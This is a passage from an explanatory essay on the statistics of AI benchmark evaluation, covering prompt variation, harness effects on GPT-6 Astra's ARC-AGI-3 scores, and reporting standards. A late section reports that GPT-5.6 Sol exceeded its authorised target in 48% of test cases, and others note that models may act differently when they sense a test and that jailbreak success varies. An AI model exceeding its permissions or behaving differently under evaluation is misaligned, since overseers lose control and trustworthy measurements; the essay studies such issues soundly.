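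The same choice exists for prompts. A company that will always use one prompt can leave out the 2 points, while a leaderboard that ranks models for the general public should include them.

### A three-point lead

Error estimates for single models can mislead when used to compare two models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. It adds that a second model with 87 correct answers may not be better, because the intervals overlap.

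That conclusion is right for these scores. Even if the second model got the same 83 questions right and four more, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125. But checking for overlap is unreliable when both models answer the same questions. A model that got the same 83 right and six more would score 89%, with an interval from about 81% to 94%. The intervals would still overlap, but the p-value would be 0.03.

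Suppose that on the 500-question benchmark, model A scores 83% and model B scores 80%. Only A is right on 32 questions and only B is right on 17, which gives A its lead of 15 questions, or three points. The standard error of the lead is about:

√(32 + 17) / 500 = 0.014, or 1.4 points

If each model had answered a different set of 500 questions, it would have been 2.5 points. So pairing the results by question helps when comparing two models, as it does when comparing two prompts.

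The next step is to add the prompts. If a prompt's effect on A is unrelated to its effect on B, the lead varies between prompts with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. The results are:

| Design | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one prompt for each model | 3.7 points | −4.3 to 10.3 |
| Same questions, ignoring variation between prompts | 1.4 points | 0.3 to 5.7 |
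| Same questions, one shared prompt | 3.2 points | −3.2 to 9.2 |
| Same questions, ten shared prompts | 1.7 points | −0.3 to 6.3 |
| Same questions, 100 shared prompts | 1.4 points | 0.2 to 5.8 |

A tester who uses one prompt has barely enough evidence to claim that A is better under that prompt, and almost none that A is better under prompts in general. Ten prompts are nearly enough to support the general claim, and 100 are enough, if A's average lead is still three points.

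The intervals in the table would be too wide if the same prompts tended to help both models, because the shared part of the effect would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If three quarters of the variance between prompts were shared, ten prompts would give an interval from 0.1 to 5.9. The evidence for shared effects is mixed, since drastic rewordings seem to affect different models more similarly than small changes of format do.

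When comparing models, then, the main drawback of not understanding a wording effect is the expense of running more prompts. Many published comparisons do not even include the error from the questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

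Changes to the rest of the test setup can shift a score by far more than three points. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most advanced model, received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each game state, carries out its moves and manages what it can remember.

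The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve each game, but the model must write visible notes about anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations to fit the context window.

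The harness is not a wording effect as defined here, because it changes what information the model has when it chooses a move. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. ARC Prize tested six settings, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
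| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same level of effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. The harness also changes how much reasoning appears to help. Scores across all six settings span 45 points with the Standard harness and about three with the Provider Adapter.

Unlike most wording effects, this one has a plausible cause that someone identified in advance. OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games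 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that the benchmark underrated its model, and its post gives no separate score for each change. But the explanation supports a prediction about other models, which nobody can yet make for the ampersand. Models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning should also gain, and Astra did so in ARC Prize's own tests two months later.

The explanation is probably incomplete. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Better handling of long histories may account for this. Oddly, Astra did worse with low effort than with none under the Standard harness. A model that does no private reasoning might put more of its thinking into its visible notes, but this is only a guess.

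Both harnesses have reasonable uses. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, while OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its own products use. The problem is comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other. The 99.9% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the model. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, many reports set this figure beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had done the same in its own launch coverage.

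With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7% and the other model scores 7.8%. The mixed comparison exaggerated Astra's lead, but the order was right. A difference in harness could easily have reversed a lead of three points.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores on its leaderboard and label each one. This kind of disclosure is useful for prompts too. When Anthropic published the sentence that raised Claude 2.1's score on a search test, readers could see what the higher score depended on, and anyone could run the test with and without that sentence. If a company does not disclose such an addition, readers may attribute the gain to the model, and testers cannot try the same sentence on rival models.

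### Showing that a model can do a task

A claim that a model can do a task needs much less sampling than a claim about which model is better. If the model succeeds under one prompt, it can do the task under at least that prompt, and failures under other prompts don't change this. In terms of accuracy:

accuracy with the best prompt found ≤ accuracy with the best possible prompt

The best prompt found therefore gives a lower bound on the model's ability, whether or not anyone can explain why the prompt works. If the Star Trek prompt had raised Llama2-70B's score on held-out questions, the gain would have shown that the model was better at arithmetic than its usual score suggested.

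A success counts only if the prompt doesn't give away the answer and the scorer marks the response correctly. The inequality applies to true accuracy, so the winning prompt should be scored on questions that weren't used to choose it. A lower bound also doesn't show that the model will succeed for ordinary users, who may never write such a prompt.

A claim about a model's success should name everything that contributed to it. Astra's 99.9% shows that it can solve nearly all of these games when it has OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

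### Showing that a model cannot do a dangerous task

The same inequality makes it hard to show that a model cannot do something, because an untried prompt might succeed where every tested one failed. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% on the public games understated its ability by a factor of almost three.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator who uses a prompt that works badly with a model learns little about what the model could do with a suitable one. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, and recommends elicitation experiments before the final test.

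A longer search gives stronger evidence that a model cannot do something, but the error calculation above does not measure how strong. That calculation estimates an average over prompts like those in the sample, while the claim covers every prompt that anyone might write, including those found by someone looking for a way to misuse the model.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.5% of independent attempts. A tester who makes 300 attempts has a 22% chance of seeing no successes, while someone who makes 1,000 has a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

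An explanation of these wording effects would be most valuable here, because it could give an upper limit on ability as well as a lower one. In a simple example from the work on filler tokens, a model's number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can chain together. That limit holds for every prompt that prevents written reasoning, including prompts nobody has tried. No comparable limit is known for tasks such as breaking into a computer system, where a model can write out its reasoning and use tools.

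Much of this argument about safety is an inference from capability tests. The rewording studies in earlier sections mostly measured accuracy in subjects such as mathematics, science and general knowledge. Wording seems likely to have similar effects on tests of dangerous knowledge that use ordinary multiple-choice questions, but those studies did not measure this.

The evidence about other parts of the setup is more direct. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and report that the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, depends on the number of attempts, the judge, the defences and the attacker's assumed abilities. Organisations make different choices about these, so their safety results are hard to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single broad safety protocol that developers of leading models consistently use.

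Models may also score low on safety tests because they refuse to answer, which is rarely a problem on ordinary mathematics tests. A scorer that looks only for correct answers will give the same mark to a model that refuses and a model that doesn't know the answer. The International Network advises evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on and to read the outputs for refusals. It also warns that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, even if the model never mentions this.

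A claim that a model does not do something harmful concerns its behaviour rather than its ability. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without OpenAI's product safeguards, attacked or otherwise went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This is good evidence that the models behave differently in this test, but much weaker evidence that Astra would stay within its limits under other instructions, just as 300 failures with one prompt do not rule out success with another.

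### What a report should disclose

Official guidance on these questions is recent and mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a public draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Princeton University notes in its comment that the draft warns that a statistical analysis may leave out variation from the prompt's format. In the example above, a report could give an error of 1.8 points when the error for prompts in general is 2.7.

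Taken together, the guidance and the calculations suggest that a report should include:

- the full prompts, including the system message, worked examples and instructions about the form of the answer
- how many prompts the evaluators tried, how they chose the final one and which questions they used to choose it
- the average score and the spread across prompts, or a statement that they tested only one
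- the model version, the provider, the harness, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- the scorer, with the share of answers it could read and the results of any human checks
- a confidence interval, with a statement of whether it covers variation in questions, runs and prompts
- for safety tests, the number of attempts, the refusal rate and whether safeguards were on

The evaluators could then report that the model in the first calculation averaged 80% over ten prompts, with a 95% interval from 76% to 84% for similar questions and prompts. If they had used only one prompt, they could have reported a narrower interval, but only for that prompt.

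The International Network advises evaluators searching for a prompt to explore with two to five questions, use 70% to 80% of the questions to improve the prompt, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. This prevents a lucky prompt from raising the reported score, but it makes the score less precise on small benchmarks. With 500 questions, only 100 to 150 would be left for the final test, and the standard error due to the choice of questions would rise from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4.0. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more, so an evaluator with few questions could reasonably keep a larger share for the final test.

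Current reports fall far short of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the reports left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developers' reports contained none of these details and the outside reports contained 16.6% of them.

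Some details may be missing from the databases that Reuel and colleagues used rather than from the original reports, so the true figures could be better. But readers who rely on these databases usually can't tell which prompt produced a score. They can also rarely check one source against another, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

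Safety tests are the main exception to full disclosure, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is also useful to an attacker. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends withholding such prompts from the public and sharing them securely with the developer or trusted government bodies. The public report can still describe the method in general terms, as long as it does not reveal how to repeat the attack.
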